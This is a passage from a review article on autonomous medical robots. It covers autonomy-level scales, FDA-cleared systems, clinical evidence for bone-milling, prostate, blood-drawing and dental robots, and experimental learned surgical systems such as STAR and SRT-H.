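# Safety and reliability of autonomous medical robots: what clinical deployment requires beyond benchmark accuracy

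## What is an autonomous medical robot?

An autonomous medical robot is a machine that chooses or carries out physical actions on a patient without a person commanding each movement. A few kinds are in ordinary clinical use, including robots that mill bone for joint implants and harvest hair follicles for transplants. Others suture, clip and cut soft tissue, but so far almost entirely in research laboratories. Autonomous robots are a minority of medical robots. In most robotic surgery, a surgeon steers every movement of the instruments, and the robot adds precision and a better view.

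Robots were first used in surgery in 1985, to take samples of brain tissue. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medical devices may be sold in the United States, cleared its first surgical robot in 1993. *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that robots' share of general surgery rose from 1.8 percent in 2012 to 15.1 percent in 2018. Since 2015 the FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" because, it says, a surgeon controls all of them directly and continuously. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the cleared robots and found that surgeons no longer control every one of them this way.

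### Remote control, fixed programs and choice

Teleoperation is direct control of a robot's movements by a person at a console, near or far. Software may change the person's input considerably, for example by filtering out tremor or scaling a large hand movement down to a small one. *Medical robotics* (Yang, Cambias and colleagues, 2017), the editorial that remains the field's main reference for grading autonomy, still classes such a robot as having no autonomy because it makes the movement the surgeon intended.

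In laser eye surgery, the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye to the machine. The lasers then cut a flap in the cornea and reshape the tissue beneath it in a programmed sequence. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, describe this as programmed rather than learned autonomy.

In a narrower sense, an autonomous machine chooses its next action based on what it senses. *ArthroCut* (2026) describes the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), an experimental system that has joined sections of small bowel in live pigs and could recover from disturbances during the procedure. A surgeon approved the plan and watched the robot work. This arrangement, in which the robot acts while a clinician can stop it or take over, is called supervised autonomy.

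The eye laser and STAR are both autonomous medical robots because nobody commands their individual movements. The laser follows a fixed program, which goes wrong when the patient does not match what the plan assumed. STAR has that problem too, and because it makes choices, it can also make bad ones.

### From sensing to movement

Roboticists describe such a machine as working in a loop of sensing, planning and acting. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* (Jorba‐Garcia, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes how robots that place dental implants work. The dentist first plans the implant's position on a three-dimensional scan of the jaw. A step called registration then matches the scan to the patient. During drilling, cameras follow markers fixed to the jaw and the drill, and a control computer locates both in one coordinate system. The computer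 compares the drill's position with the plan and moves the arm accordingly, while force sensors measure the bone's resistance. If the patient's head shifts, the next pass through the loop detects the change. A registration error is a harder problem, because the arm can then follow its planned path exactly and still drill in the wrong place.

Systems differ in how much planning they do within the loop. In a scripted system, the plan exists before the procedure begins, and the loop only makes the tool follow it. A modular system has separate programs for recognising the anatomy, choosing a path and controlling the motors, so engineers can test each program and inspect its output. An end-to-end system is a single trained network that maps camera images to movements, with no separate hand-built planning stage to inspect.

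A robot's policy is the program that turns what it senses into its next movement, and is now usually a trained neural network. A common way to produce one is imitation learning, in which people perform the task many times and training adjusts the network until it reproduces their recorded movements. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026), a paper on robotic removal of kidney tumours, gives the usual view that approaches built on explicit models favour predictability and safety, while learned ones favour adaptability. Some designs fall between the two. In the system described in *ArthroCut*, which cuts bone in knee replacement, a learned policy outputs a series of standard movements in a form that can be verified.

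A robot's reported abilities also depend on where it was tested. A phantom is an artificial model of tissue or anatomy. Ex vivo work uses a cadaver or tissue removed from the body, and in vivo work takes place in a living animal or person. These settings differ greatly. For example, a phantom does not bleed, and tissue removed from the body does not move with breathing. In *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider a phantom or simulation study sufficient for comparing algorithms early on, but not for making claims about patients. They think an animal study can provide evidence that tissue contact is safe but may miss the burden a robot puts on a clinic's workflow.

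### The levels of autonomy

Carmakers had an agreed scale for automated driving before medicine had anything similar. In 2017, Yang and colleagues proposed six levels of autonomy for medical robots, from 0 to 5. Lee and colleagues later adapted them to surgery as the Levels of Autonomy in Surgical Robotics (LASR), with more precise wording about who plans, approves and carries out each action.

| Level | Yang and colleagues | LASR, from Lee and colleagues | Example |
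|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy; includes teleoperated robots | No robot at all | Surgery by hand (LASR) |
| 1 | Robot guides or assists; person keeps continuous control | Surgeon directly controls every movement; includes teleoperation | The da Vinci Surgical System (LASR) |
| 2 | Robot performs a specific task that a person starts | Robot runs preprogrammed actions using information the surgeon supplies | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a waterjet |
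| 3 | Robot generates strategies; person selects or approves one | Robot proposes plans for the individual patient, executes the approved one and updates it from what it monitors | ARTAS iX, which harvests hair follicles |
| 4 | Robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | Robot selects the best plan, the surgeon approves it, and the robot can finish without help | None cleared |
| 5 | Robot performs an entire operation with no human | Robot plans and operates without approval and copes with every complication | None |

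The two scales differ at the lowest levels. A teleoperated robot is level 0 on Yang and colleagues' scale and level 1 on LASR, so the meaning of "level 1" in a paper depends on which scale it uses. The higher levels mostly match. Between levels 1 and 2, the surgeon goes from steering the robot continuously to giving it separate commands. At level 3 the robot drafts and executes the plan, and at level 4 it also chooses which plan to use.

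Lee and colleagues applied LASR to the surgical robots that the FDA cleared from 2015 to 2023, including older models with new clearances in that period. They screened 37,981 database records and identified 49 distinct robots. Of these, 42 were at level 1, four at level 2 and three at level 3, with none higher. The level 3 robots were TSolution One, which mills bone for hip and knee implants; the ARTAS iX; and iSR'obot Mona Lisa, a system for prostate biopsy.

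Forty-four of the 49 robots reached the market through the FDA's 510(k) pathway, in which a manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The other five went through De Novo, a route for devices with no such predecessor. Only 19 had accompanying data from clinical testing. The more autonomous robots had clinical data more often. All three at level 3 had it, as did three of the four at level 2, but only 13 of the 42 at level 1. With so few robots at the upper levels, this pattern is suggestive at most, and having some clinical data is a low standard of evidence. Only two robots had machine learning features in their FDA submissions, though manufacturers advertised such features for three more whose FDA summaries did not mention them.

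One researcher did the screening for this count, partly from manufacturers' websites, and the definition of a surgical robot excluded machines that deliver radiation or focused ultrasound without an incision. The count is also nearly three years old. No similar count seems to have appeared since, and *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a systematic review from August 2026, still relies on it.

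### Cases that strain the scale

Robots that cut bone have been assigned three different levels of autonomy. Gumbs and colleagues put them at level 4 because the robot removes the bone itself once the surgeon has validated the plan. Lee and colleagues put TSolution One at level 3 because its software also drafts the plan. Jorba‐Garcia and colleagues, who use the 2017 scale, put the dental robot Yakebot at level 2 because its task was defined in advance, even though it can reach the site and drill the jawbone on its own.

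Level 4 is the hardest of these ratings to defend, because both scales reserve it for a machine that makes some decision a doctor would otherwise make, and a robot executing a validated plan does not. Even level 3 seems too high for TSolution One. Under LASR, a level 3 robot must constantly monitor the surgical environment and update its strategy, but Lee and colleagues list no such updating among this machine's features. Laser eye surgery, which Gumbs and colleagues also place at level 4, seems to fit level 2 as LASR words it, because the surgeon supplies the parameters and the machine runs a preset sequence.

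Gumbs and colleagues put the cardiac pacemaker at level 5 "in all but name". For years, it senses the heart's activity, decides when to deliver a pulse and delivers it, with no clinician involved. But it makes the same narrow decision over and over, whereas level 5 on either surgical scale means handling a whole operation. A single number has to cover both the breadth of the task and the degree of independence from supervision, and the pacemaker is at the low end of the first and the high end of the second.

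LASR grades a robot by the most it can do by itself, which may be a small part of what happens in a given procedure. CorPath GRX, a robot for threading wires and catheters through blood vessels, is at level 2 because it offers a set of automated movements, but its operator still works with a joystick. Yang, Kang and colleagues observe that existing catheter robots often amount to teleoperated versions of ordinary catheters.

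### The humanoid robots of July 2026

Press coverage can blur the line between teleoperation and autonomy. In July 2026, *Nature* published work in which a humanoid robot removed the gallbladders of two live pigs. ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026) credited the robots in its headline and mentioned only in the captions that surgeons guided them. *US scientists use Chinese humanoid robot to carry out keyhole surgery* (Shi, 2026) stated directly under the headline that surgeons controlled the robot remotely.

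Liang, Thareja and colleagues (2026), in *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery*, mounted ordinary hand-held keyhole instruments on a Unitree G1, a commercially available humanoid. One senior surgeon operated it from a console in both cases. The surgeon's hand movements determined where each instrument's tip went, and the software did the difficult calculation of how to move the robot's wrist to get it there while the instrument pivoted about its entry port. This is level 0 on the 2017 scale and level 1 on LASR.

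People also did more of the work than the headlines suggested. The team had no clip applier the robot could use, so surgeons clipped the duct and artery by conventional keyhole technique. ABC News reported, citing the university, that two humanoids completed the second operation. According to Liang and colleagues, a second humanoid briefly held the camera and retracted tissue in the first operation, and human assistants did most of the bedside work in both.

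The hardware results were mixed. The team completed both operations without switching to conventional surgery, and the surgeon's active time at the console fell from 56 minutes in the first to 32 in the second. The second pig had minor bile spillage and bleeding from the liver bed, which the team controlled. The team had to set up or reposition the robot eight times in the first case and four in the second. In bench tests, the instrument tip strayed about 1.3 millimetres from a straight line, but about 10 millimetres from a circle 80 millimetres across, where clinical robots achieve errors of around one millimetre. In a standard peg-moving exercise, 13 surgeons averaged 118 seconds with a da Vinci Xi, 560 with the humanoid and 878 with hand-held wristed instruments. Four members of the surgical team rated the system's readiness for clinical use at 2.5 out of 5 on average. These results help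 assess whether a humanoid body can hold surgical tools well enough, but they aren't evidence about a robot's judgement because the robot made no decisions of its own.

### Why a level of autonomy is not a level of risk

The scale does not rank robots by danger across different tasks. Lee and colleagues themselves caution that risk depends on the procedure, and Wu and colleagues list the relevant factors: how invasive the action is, how vulnerable the patient is, how urgent the situation is, and whether a person could realistically take over. Yang and colleagues expect the risk of a harmful malfunction to grow as human oversight shrinks, which is plausible for one robot doing one task.

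Systems with the same level of autonomy can carry different risks. Wu and colleagues' review gives the same grade, task-based autonomy, to a robot that scans the thyroid with an ultrasound probe and a system that automatically carries out steps in placing a graft inside a diseased aorta. The graft system's first trial in people had four patients. If the thyroid robot produces a poor image, someone can repeat the scan. A comparable error inside the aorta, the body's largest artery, could kill the patient, and it may not be possible to pause and think. A low level of autonomy doesn't guarantee safety either, since the bile spillage in the second pig happened while a surgeon was at the controls.

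Some recent proposals therefore describe more than a robot's level of autonomy. *The robotic PIANO*, a review from October 2026, proposes that developers state which function they have automated (gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision or carrying out an action), what conditions it needs and how it hands control back. *ARC* (2026), a governance scheme for autonomous robots of all kinds, grades autonomy from A0 to A5 and bodily contact from C0 to C3, then limits autonomy according to the type of contact. Robots that give physical assistance may have at most supervised task autonomy. Those that perform clinical actions on the body may have at most assisted execution, in which the robot is an instrument under continuous supervision. Separating the two scales is sensible, but the limit on clinical actions, taken literally, would exclude the bone-milling robots that the FDA has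 already cleared.

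## Where do robots already act on patients by themselves?

Robots already act on patients by themselves in a small number of procedures, some of them decades old. In most of these, a clinician decides what to do and where, and the robot carries out the movement. The table lists the main examples.

| Robot and task | What a person settles first | What the machine then does alone | Approval or clinical use |
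|---|---|---|---|
| TSolution One, bone milling | The implant and its position | Mills the bone to the planned shape | US, 2015 |
| AquaBeam, prostate surgery | The boundary of the tissue to remove | Sweeps a waterjet through that tissue | US, 2017 |
| ARTAS iX, hair transplants | The area to harvest | Selects follicles and cuts around them | US, 2011 (first version) |
| Excimer laser, eye surgery | The correction to the cornea | Reshapes the cornea | US since 1995, and many other countries |
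| Yakebot, dental implants | The implant's position and the drill's path | Drills the jawbone | In clinical use in China |
| MagicNurse, blood drawing | Whether the patient is suitable | Finds a vein and fills the tubes | China |
| Aletta, blood drawing | Which tubes to fill | Finds a vein, fills the tubes and applies a bandage | Europe, 2024; US, August 2026 |

### Bone milling

ROBODOC was the first robot to cut bone for hip implants by itself, starting in Sacramento, California, in 1992. It milled the cavity in the thigh bone that holds the implant's stem. Surgeons first screwed metal pins into the bone as landmarks, scanned the leg, and used the scan to choose the implant and its position. During the operation, they exposed the bone, clamped it to the robot, and used the pins to match the scan to the bone's position. The cutter then followed its programmed path while a surgeon watched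 with a stop button within reach. If the bone shifted, a motion sensor halted the cutter.

Honl, Dierk and colleagues (2003), in *Comparison of robotic-assisted and manual implantation of a primary total hip replacement*, randomly assigned 154 patients to hip replacement with the ROBODOC robot or by hand. The robot placed implants more accurately, leaving patients' legs closer to equal in length and the stems straighter in the bone. But the system failed in 13 of the 74 robotic operations, or 18 percent, and surgeons had to finish those by hand. The robotic operations also took about 25 minutes longer on average.

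The more serious problem appeared after surgery. Of the 61 patients whose robotic operation was completed, 11 later dislocated the new hip, compared with three of the 80 in the manual group. Eight of the 61 needed another operation because of repeated dislocation or a pronounced limp. In each of these operations, the surgeons found a ruptured tendon of the gluteus medius, a muscle that steadies the hip. ROBODOC's plan described the bone but not the surrounding muscles, so the robot could mill the cavity correctly even when the patient's hip no longer worked properly.

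Germany became ROBODOC's largest market after a Frankfurt hospital began using it in 1994. Many patients later brought claims, alleging that muscle or nerve damage had left them limping or in pain. In 2006 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, held that doctors should have told a woman who suffered nerve damage after a 1995 operation that a new method might carry unknown risks. She still lost, because nerve damage was a known risk of hip replacement and the doctors had warned her about it.

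While TSolution One, ROBODOC's successor, mills the bone, the surgeon watches the monitor and the cutting tool, according to Lee and colleagues. Its manufacturer, Think Surgical, has since moved partly toward tools that the surgeon controls. With the company's hand-held TMINI, which the FDA cleared for knee surgery in 2023, the surgeon moves the tool and the robot keeps it aligned with the plan.

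### Prostate, scalp and cornea

AquaBeam treats an enlarged prostate, which can press on the urethra and block the flow of urine. The surgeon passes a handpiece through the urethra, places an ultrasound probe in the rectum, and marks the tissue to remove on the ultrasound image. The surgeon can leave out the area around the ejaculatory ducts. The robot then moves a high-pressure jet of saline through the marked region while the surgeon watches on live ultrasound and can stop the jet by lifting a foot from a pedal. Because the jet is not hot, it doesn't seal blood vessels as it cuts, and the surgeon has to control the bleeding afterwards.

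This robot has some of the best trial evidence of any in the table. In the *WATER* trial, Gilling, Barber and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 181 men to AquaBeam or to the standard operation, in which a surgeon shaves the tissue away with an electrically heated loop. The patients did not know which they had received. After six months, symptom scores on a 35-point scale had improved by 16.9 points with AquaBeam and 15.1 with standard surgery. Complications that persisted or needed treatment, the main safety measure, occurred in 26 percent of the AquaBeam group and 42 percent of the standard group. Among sexually active men, 10 percent lost the ability to ejaculate after AquaBeam and 36 percent after standard surgery.

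The robot removed the tissue in about 4 minutes and the surgeons in about 27, although total operating times were nearly the same. The manufacturer funded the trial. Because the trial compared two complete treatments, it can't separate the effect of the robot's autonomy from the effects of using cold water instead of heat or planning the cut on ultrasound beforehand. This hardly matters to a patient choosing between the two operations, but it means the trial can't show that autonomous cutting is itself safer than cutting by hand.

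ARTAS iX makes many more choices per procedure, but each one matters less. The clinician stretches a patch of scalp at the back of the head inside a frame with visual markers. Cameras then locate the hairs, and software selects which follicles to take and calculates the angle at which each grows. The robot lines up a small punch and cuts around the follicle, and staff lift the graft out. The manufacturer, quoted by Lee and colleagues, says the system tracks the follicles continuously and adjusts when the patient moves. A mistake usually cuts a follicle in two, which is seldom dangerous but is a real loss to a patient with little hair to spare.

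In laser eye surgery, the most familiar of these procedures, the laser runs a programmed sequence while a tracker follows the eye, shifts the beam to match small movements, and interrupts treatment if the eye moves too far. Gumbs and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in stereotactic radiosurgery, where a robotic platform delivers a planned dose of radiation to a target in the brain while a clinician supervises.

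The eye laser also shows that carrying out a plan well doesn't guarantee a good result. Eydelman, Hilmantel and colleagues (2017) followed 574 people having LASIK, the most common form of laser eye surgery, in the two PROWL studies. More than 95 percent were satisfied with their vision afterwards. Yet over 40 percent of those who had no visual symptoms such as halos or glare before surgery reported new ones three months later. Fewer than 1 percent had great difficulty with everyday activities because of them. Some of these symptoms come from the treatment itself, and a more precise laser would not necessarily prevent them.

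### Blood drawing

Blood drawing differs from the procedures above because the machine chooses its own target and nobody checks that choice before the needle goes in. Rutgers' *First clinical trial of an automated blood drawing and testing device* reports an overall success rate of 87 percent for an early prototype tried on only 31 people. Two later machines, tested in much larger trials, are in routine use.

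MagicNurse, a blood-collection robot made in Beijing, uses visible and near-infrared light to find a vein at the elbow. It plans the needle's angle and path, inserts the needle, fills the tubes and tips each one six times to mix the blood. *Clinical application of a fully automated blood collection robot* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2023) describes its use at Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai from September 2021 to August 2022. China's regulator had already approved the machine. The paper lists the manufacturer as one of its affiliations.

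The robot obtained a usable sample from 5,628 of the 5,966 patients it punctured, a headline success rate of 94.3 percent. That rate leaves out some of the 6,255 patients who had agreed to use the robot. Staff excluded 164 because of tattoos or scars, 75 changed their minds, and the robot rejected 50, in some cases because it could not identify a vein. The success rate among everyone who had agreed was 90 percent.

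Wang and colleagues also had both a nurse and the robot draw blood from 154 volunteers. Ninety found the nurse's needle more painful, and 17 found the robot's more painful. The robot filled every tube adequately, whereas the nurses underfilled 60 of 616. But the robot was much slower, taking 205 seconds for four tubes compared with 52 by hand. Of the 46 volunteers who would not use it again, 29 said the wait was the reason.

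Aletta, a blood-drawing robot made by the Dutch company Vitestro, finds veins mainly with ultrasound. It first uses near-infrared light to model the arm and find a place to start. An ultrasound probe then scans for a vein and measures its depth, diameter and direction. Doppler ultrasound, which detects the direction of blood flow, distinguishes veins from arteries. Luuk Giesen, the company's chief medical officer, said in the Clinical Chemistry Podcast's *Performance, safety, and patient experience of an autonomous robotic phlebotomy device* (2026) that the device uses the ultrasound images to decide whether to puncture. He said near-infrared light alone cannot show the deeper veins of many patients who have obesity or whose veins are difficult to access.

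In August 2026, the FDA authorised Aletta, a robot that draws blood, for adults in outpatient settings. A supervisor trained in drawing blood loads the labelled tubes, and either the supervisor or the patient presses the start button. If the patient moves too much, the needle detaches automatically and the draw stops. Other sensors can pause the procedure and alert the supervisor. The FDA allows one supervisor to oversee up to three machines.

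The published evidence comes from ADOPT, a trial that Giesen led in three Dutch outpatient departments in 2025. epocrates' *First autonomous blood draw robot authorized by FDA* (2026) reports that Aletta succeeded at the first attempt in 94.5 percent of the 1,633 patients it punctured. The success rate was 92.7 percent among patients who described their veins as difficult. Adverse events, all mild, followed 0.6 percent of draws, and the most common was a fainting-type reaction. A draw took about two and a half minutes.

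Aletta had scanned another 110 patients without finding a suitable vein. Including them lowers its success rate to 88.5 percent, so about one patient in nine left the machine without a blood sample. ADOPT had no control group, and the 93 to 97 percent that epocrates gives for trained US staff comes from earlier publications. Those staff may have attempted patients whom Aletta would have screened out, which weakens the comparison. The FDA qualifies its claim, calling the device comparable to or better than trained staff "when it proceeds with a stick". The clinical data behind that judgement remain unpublished.

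Screening makes the machine safer because it leaves poor veins alone instead of trying anyway, and those patients can walk over to a phlebotomist. But a clinic has to keep enough phlebotomists for the patients the machine can't serve and for those who prefer a person, who made up 18 percent of the patients surveyed after their draw. A Vitestro executive told Albert, writing in *CAP Today*, that Aletta had completed more than 6,000 draws and was in routine use in several European countries within about a year of its European approval.

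### Dental implants

Dental robots have more randomised trials than blood-drawing robots, but most of those trials tested machines that share the drilling with a dentist. Ainoosah, Al‐Gabri and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Computer‐Assisted Dental Implant Surgery Versus Free‐Hand and Guided Techniques*, pooled seven trials, six from China and one from India, with 529 implants in total. Five used semi-active robots. In a typical semi-active system, the arm holds the drill at the planned position and angle, the dentist pushes it into the bone, and the arm stops it at the planned depth. *Robots at the Chairside*, a review of dental robots, describes Yomi, a broadly similar American system, as guiding the dentist's hand while the dentist controls the drill.

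The large gains over freehand surgery all come from these shared systems. Across five trials, the robots reduced the error in the implant's angle by 4.6 degrees on average and the error at its tip by 1.1 millimetres. The largest Chinese trial, *Comparative analysis of dental implant placement accuracy* (2024), had 140 patients at four centres. The average angular error was about 2 degrees with the robot and 7 degrees freehand. The organisers did not register the trial before recruiting patients, which makes it harder to check whether they changed their planned analysis.

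Only two trials tested robots that drill by themselves, with a total of 35 patients assigned to the robot. In one, which used Yakebot, the surgeon first recorded the drill's route outside the mouth, and the robot then followed it to the site, cut the hole and withdrew. In the comparison group, the surgeon held the drill and steered by a live display, a method called dynamic navigation. Each group had 20 patients and used the same tracking cameras, so the trial isolated the effect of who moved the drill. The average angular error was 1.0 degree with Yakebot and 1.8 degrees with the surgeon. The distance errors were almost identical, but drilling and placing the implant took 22 minutes with the robot and 14 without it.

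Shi, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Implant Precision with Robots, Navigation, or Static Guides*, divided 45 patients among an autonomous robot called YaZhi, dynamic navigation and a 3D-printed guide that fits over the teeth and holds the drill in line. The robot and the printed guide had the same average error at the top of the implant, 1.1 millimetres. The robot had less error along the line of the teeth, but surgery took 21 minutes with the robot and about 7 with the guide. Patients who had the guide also reported better oral health-related quality of life three days later.

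A person had to take over in one of those 35 robotic operations. In Shi, Wu and colleagues' trial, YaZhi's drill strayed significantly after calibration, the system's safety protocol detected the deviation, and the surgeon placed the implant by hand. Ainoosah and colleagues report that the accuracy analysis left this case out, although the trial's abstract counts all 15 patients in the robot group. Leaving it out would overstate the robot's accuracy by omitting a calibration failure, which patients would want counted.

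When the two autonomous trials are pooled, the robots' angular error is 0.77 degrees lower than that of dynamic navigation, with no significant difference in position. Ainoosah and colleagues rate the angular result as high-certainty evidence, which seems generous for two trials of this size, though they also advise caution. The trials don't show that the extra accuracy helps patients. No validated threshold links a given error to a worse outcome, and no trial followed patients for longer than six months. No implants were lost in the robot group of either autonomous trial, but there were too few patients to learn much about rare failures.

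Other evidence doesn't settle whether the robot should do the drilling alone. *The evolution of robotics*, a review of dental systems, describes a phantom experiment in which Yakebot had the smallest position errors but the semi-active Remebot had the smallest angular error. *Clinical Accuracy and Patient Experience Following Robotic-Assisted Full-Arch Implant Rehabilitation* reports that Yakebot's average position errors were below half a millimetre in a small series of patients who needed a whole row of teeth replaced, but the study had no comparison group.

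### Robotic ultrasound

An ultrasound robot keeps its probe outside the body, but it still has to press firmly enough to get a clear image without hurting the patient, and follow the body as the patient breathes and shifts. Wu and colleagues suggest that such a robot should repeat the step, slow down or ask for human review when the image is poor or the patient moves.

Commercial use of ultrasound robots is limited. A Danish company, Ropca, sells one in Europe called ARTHUR, which scans the hands of people with rheumatoid arthritis. The thyroid scanner in Wu and colleagues' review is a research system. Aletta may be the best-tested ultrasound robot, although it isn't sold as one. It moves a probe over each patient's arm, interprets the images and inserts a needle within minutes, and the result quickly shows whether it interpreted them correctly. A diagnostic scan has no such immediate check.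 If the robot misses a small thyroid nodule, the images may still look good and nobody may notice the error for months.

### What the successful robots have in common

Each of these robots does one narrow job on a target that is rigid, held still or tracked by sensors. In most cases, a clinician has approved a plan before the robot moves. If the robot stops partway, the patient is left in a condition a clinician can manage. A surgeon can finish milling a bone or drilling a jaw by hand, and a nurse can try the needle in the other arm.

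ROBODOC had all of these features and still injured people, so they are not enough to make a robot safe. Its stop button was little help because the damage didn't look like a fault as it happened. The plan also has to include whatever the robot could harm on the way to its target.

A robot's target doesn't have to be rigid, but it has to stay within the margin of error that the surrounding anatomy allows. AquaBeam, for example, cuts the prostate, which is soft and changes shape as the jet removes tissue, so the boundary the surgeon drew gradually becomes less accurate. The error is limited because a bracket holds the handpiece in place, the cutting lasts only a few minutes, and the surgeon can compare the plan with the live image throughout. The middle of the gland also tolerates imprecision, because a little tissue left behind does no immediate harm and the surgeon can make another pass.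 The same error near the muscle that controls urination could leave a man incontinent.

The case for requiring someone to approve the plan is weaker for blood drawing. Nobody approves the vein that the Aletta robot chooses, but the robot applies set criteria for the vein's size, depth and direction, makes no attempt if no vein qualifies, and releases the needle if the arm moves too far. This seems reasonable because a failed attempt usually leaves the patient with a bruise and a second needle stick. A surgeon should see the plan before a robot mills bone, because bone doesn't grow back as easily.

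Even for blood drawing, the good results depend on the patient. The ADOPT patients were outpatients who had agreed to try the machine, and most could presumably keep an arm still for two and a half minutes. A frightened child or a confused patient in an emergency department would be a much harder test, and the FDA's authorisation doesn't cover either.

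## What have learned surgical robots done in experiments?

Bowel, gallbladder and appendix are harder for a robot to operate on than bone. They stretch and slide when an instrument touches them, so a plan made before the operation quickly goes out of date. Research teams have still had robots stitch, clip and cut these organs. Earlier systems used planning software that engineers wrote for one task, and newer ones use policies trained on recorded surgery or in simulators. Several of the experiments used live animals. People did part of the work in all the experiments, and how much they did matters as much as the success rate.

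### STAR: engineered stitching in live pigs

STAR, the robot that sews bowel, is the main point of comparison for the learned systems that followed. In *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis*, Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2022) had STAR rejoin small bowel through keyhole incisions, first on phantoms and then in four live pigs. The main danger with such a join, called an anastomosis, is that it leaks.

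One of STAR's two arms holds a motorised suturing tool. The other holds a camera system that measures the tissue's shape and detects near-infrared markers, which the team had placed at the corners of the bowel. A neural network followed the markers to detect the pause between breaths. While the tissue was still, conventional software planned two sets of stitches, one evenly spaced and one with extra stitches at the corners, and the operator picked one. The robot then placed a stitch, waited for an assistant to clear the loose thread, and pulled the stitch tight. After each stitch it scanned the bowel again, and if the tissue had moved more than 3 millimetres it prompted the operator to start a new plan. When a stitch missed, the operator adjusted the tool's position and had the robot repeat the stitch.

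On phantoms, STAR placed 83 percent of its 118 stitches correctly on the first attempt. It spaced them more evenly than surgeons did with hand-held instruments or a da Vinci robot. It took 55 minutes on average, about as long as the surgeons with hand-held instruments (51 minutes) but much longer than those with the da Vinci (32 minutes).

In the live operations, the operator also fine-tuned the robot's starting position and approved the firing of the needle for safety. The robot placed 66 percent of the 86 stitches correctly at the first attempt. Saeidi and colleagues attribute the extra attempts to problems that the phantom lacked, such as swollen tissue that didn't fit in the tool's jaws, gas leaking from the abdomen, and differences in the animals' size. A surgeon who operated on a fifth pig by hand, as a control, placed 57 percent of 21 stitches correctly at the first attempt and finished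 in 26 minutes, while STAR averaged 62.

After a week, the team removed the joins and inflated them to a maximum of 1.2 pounds per square inch. The surgeon's join held at that pressure, as did two of STAR's. The other two gave way at 0.23 and 0.12. Under the microscope, the healing looked similar in all five pigs. Saeidi and colleagues conclude that the robot could match expert surgeons at making leak-free joins. That is generous, because half the robot's joins failed at a fifth or less of the pressure the surgeon's join withstood, but one control animal is too few to show that the robot was worse either.

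### SRT-H: instructions in words

STAR's planning software was specific to sewing bowel, so a different operation would have needed new software. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used imitation learning instead. Its system, the Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer, controls a research version of the da Vinci and carries out one phase of gallbladder removal. In this phase the surgeon closes two tubes with clips, usually the duct that drains the gallbladder and the artery that supplies it, and then cuts them.

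The phase consists of 17 tasks. The robot grasps the neck of the gallbladder, then puts three clips on each tube and cuts it, returning to its starting position after every clip and cut. Long sequences are hard for robots because every task has to succeed. If a robot succeeded at each task 98 percent of the time and could not correct mistakes, it would complete all 17 in about 71 percent of operations. The *SRT-H* project page therefore argues for building systems that recover from small errors, because no learned robot will avoid them all.

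SRT-H divides the work between two networks, which run in a loop:

1. Every three seconds, a high-level network takes in the five latest images from the endoscope, the camera inside the body.
2. It outputs the next task in words, such as placing the second clip on the left tube. It also outputs a corrective instruction, such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and a flag for whether the robot needs correcting.
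3. If the flag is off, the low-level network receives the task. If the flag is on, it receives the correction instead.
4. The low-level network combines that instruction with images from the endoscope and from small cameras on the instruments, and generates about two seconds of movement.

Corrections needed their own training data, because recordings of flawless surgery contain no examples of recovering from errors. For *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026), two research assistants trained by a surgical resident recorded more than 18,000 demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders. In some, they deliberately started with an instrument in the wrong place, then recorded the recovery. To get many recordings from one organ, they mostly used clips that didn't lock and stopped short of closing the scissors.

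The team then tested the robot on eight gallbladders not used in its training, and it completed all 17 tasks on each. It missed grasps, overshot with the clip applier and once aimed a clip at both tubes together, but the high-level network's instructions corrected these errors. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, DeepLearning.AI's account of the study, this network identified the next task with 97 percent accuracy and the need for a correction with 95 percent, but it picked the right correction, out of 18 kinds, only 70 percent of the time. Wrong corrections presumably didn't make the robot fail because another instruction followed three seconds later. In a living patient, pulling an artery the wrong way for three seconds could do harm that the next instruction can't undo.

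The robot moved its instruments more smoothly and over a shorter distance than an expert surgeon, but took about 41 percent longer. For this comparison, the team modified the instruments to make the motions of clipping and cutting without altering the tissue, so that the surgeon and the robot could work on the same organs.

In the eight runs that Kim and colleagues describe as fully autonomous, without human intervention, the robot controlled the instruments' movements, but people loaded each clip and swapped the clip applier for scissors while the robot paused. For the training organs, Hansen and colleagues report that people first dissected the tissue around the two tubes until both were clearly visible, and excluded about 10 percent of the organs because the tubes crossed or branched abnormally. A third robotic arm held the gallbladder almost upright, and a clamp stopped bile from leaking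 out. If the team prepared the eight test organs in the same way, the robot started after someone had already found and separated the right structures, which is much of the skill in the operation.

The organs came from dead pigs, so there was no blood flow and no breathing. The team used red dye to imitate blood, which was not in the policy's training data, and reports that the policy still performed well. Dye changes how the scene looks, but a bleeding artery keeps filling it with blood and has to be stopped. ZME Science's *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans* notes that the cameras on the instruments were too bulky to fit through keyhole ports. Its headline is wrong, because the robot performed only one phase of the operation and had help. Medical Design Briefs' *Autonomous Surgery* reports that the group plans to move on to live animals, and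 credits the gallbladder result to STAR.

The experiment showed that a learned policy can carry out a long surgical sequence on organs it hasn't seen before and correct its own mistakes, without markers or a hand-built plan. But eight successes are too few to rule out a substantial failure rate, even on organs as well prepared as these.

### Robots as surgical assistants

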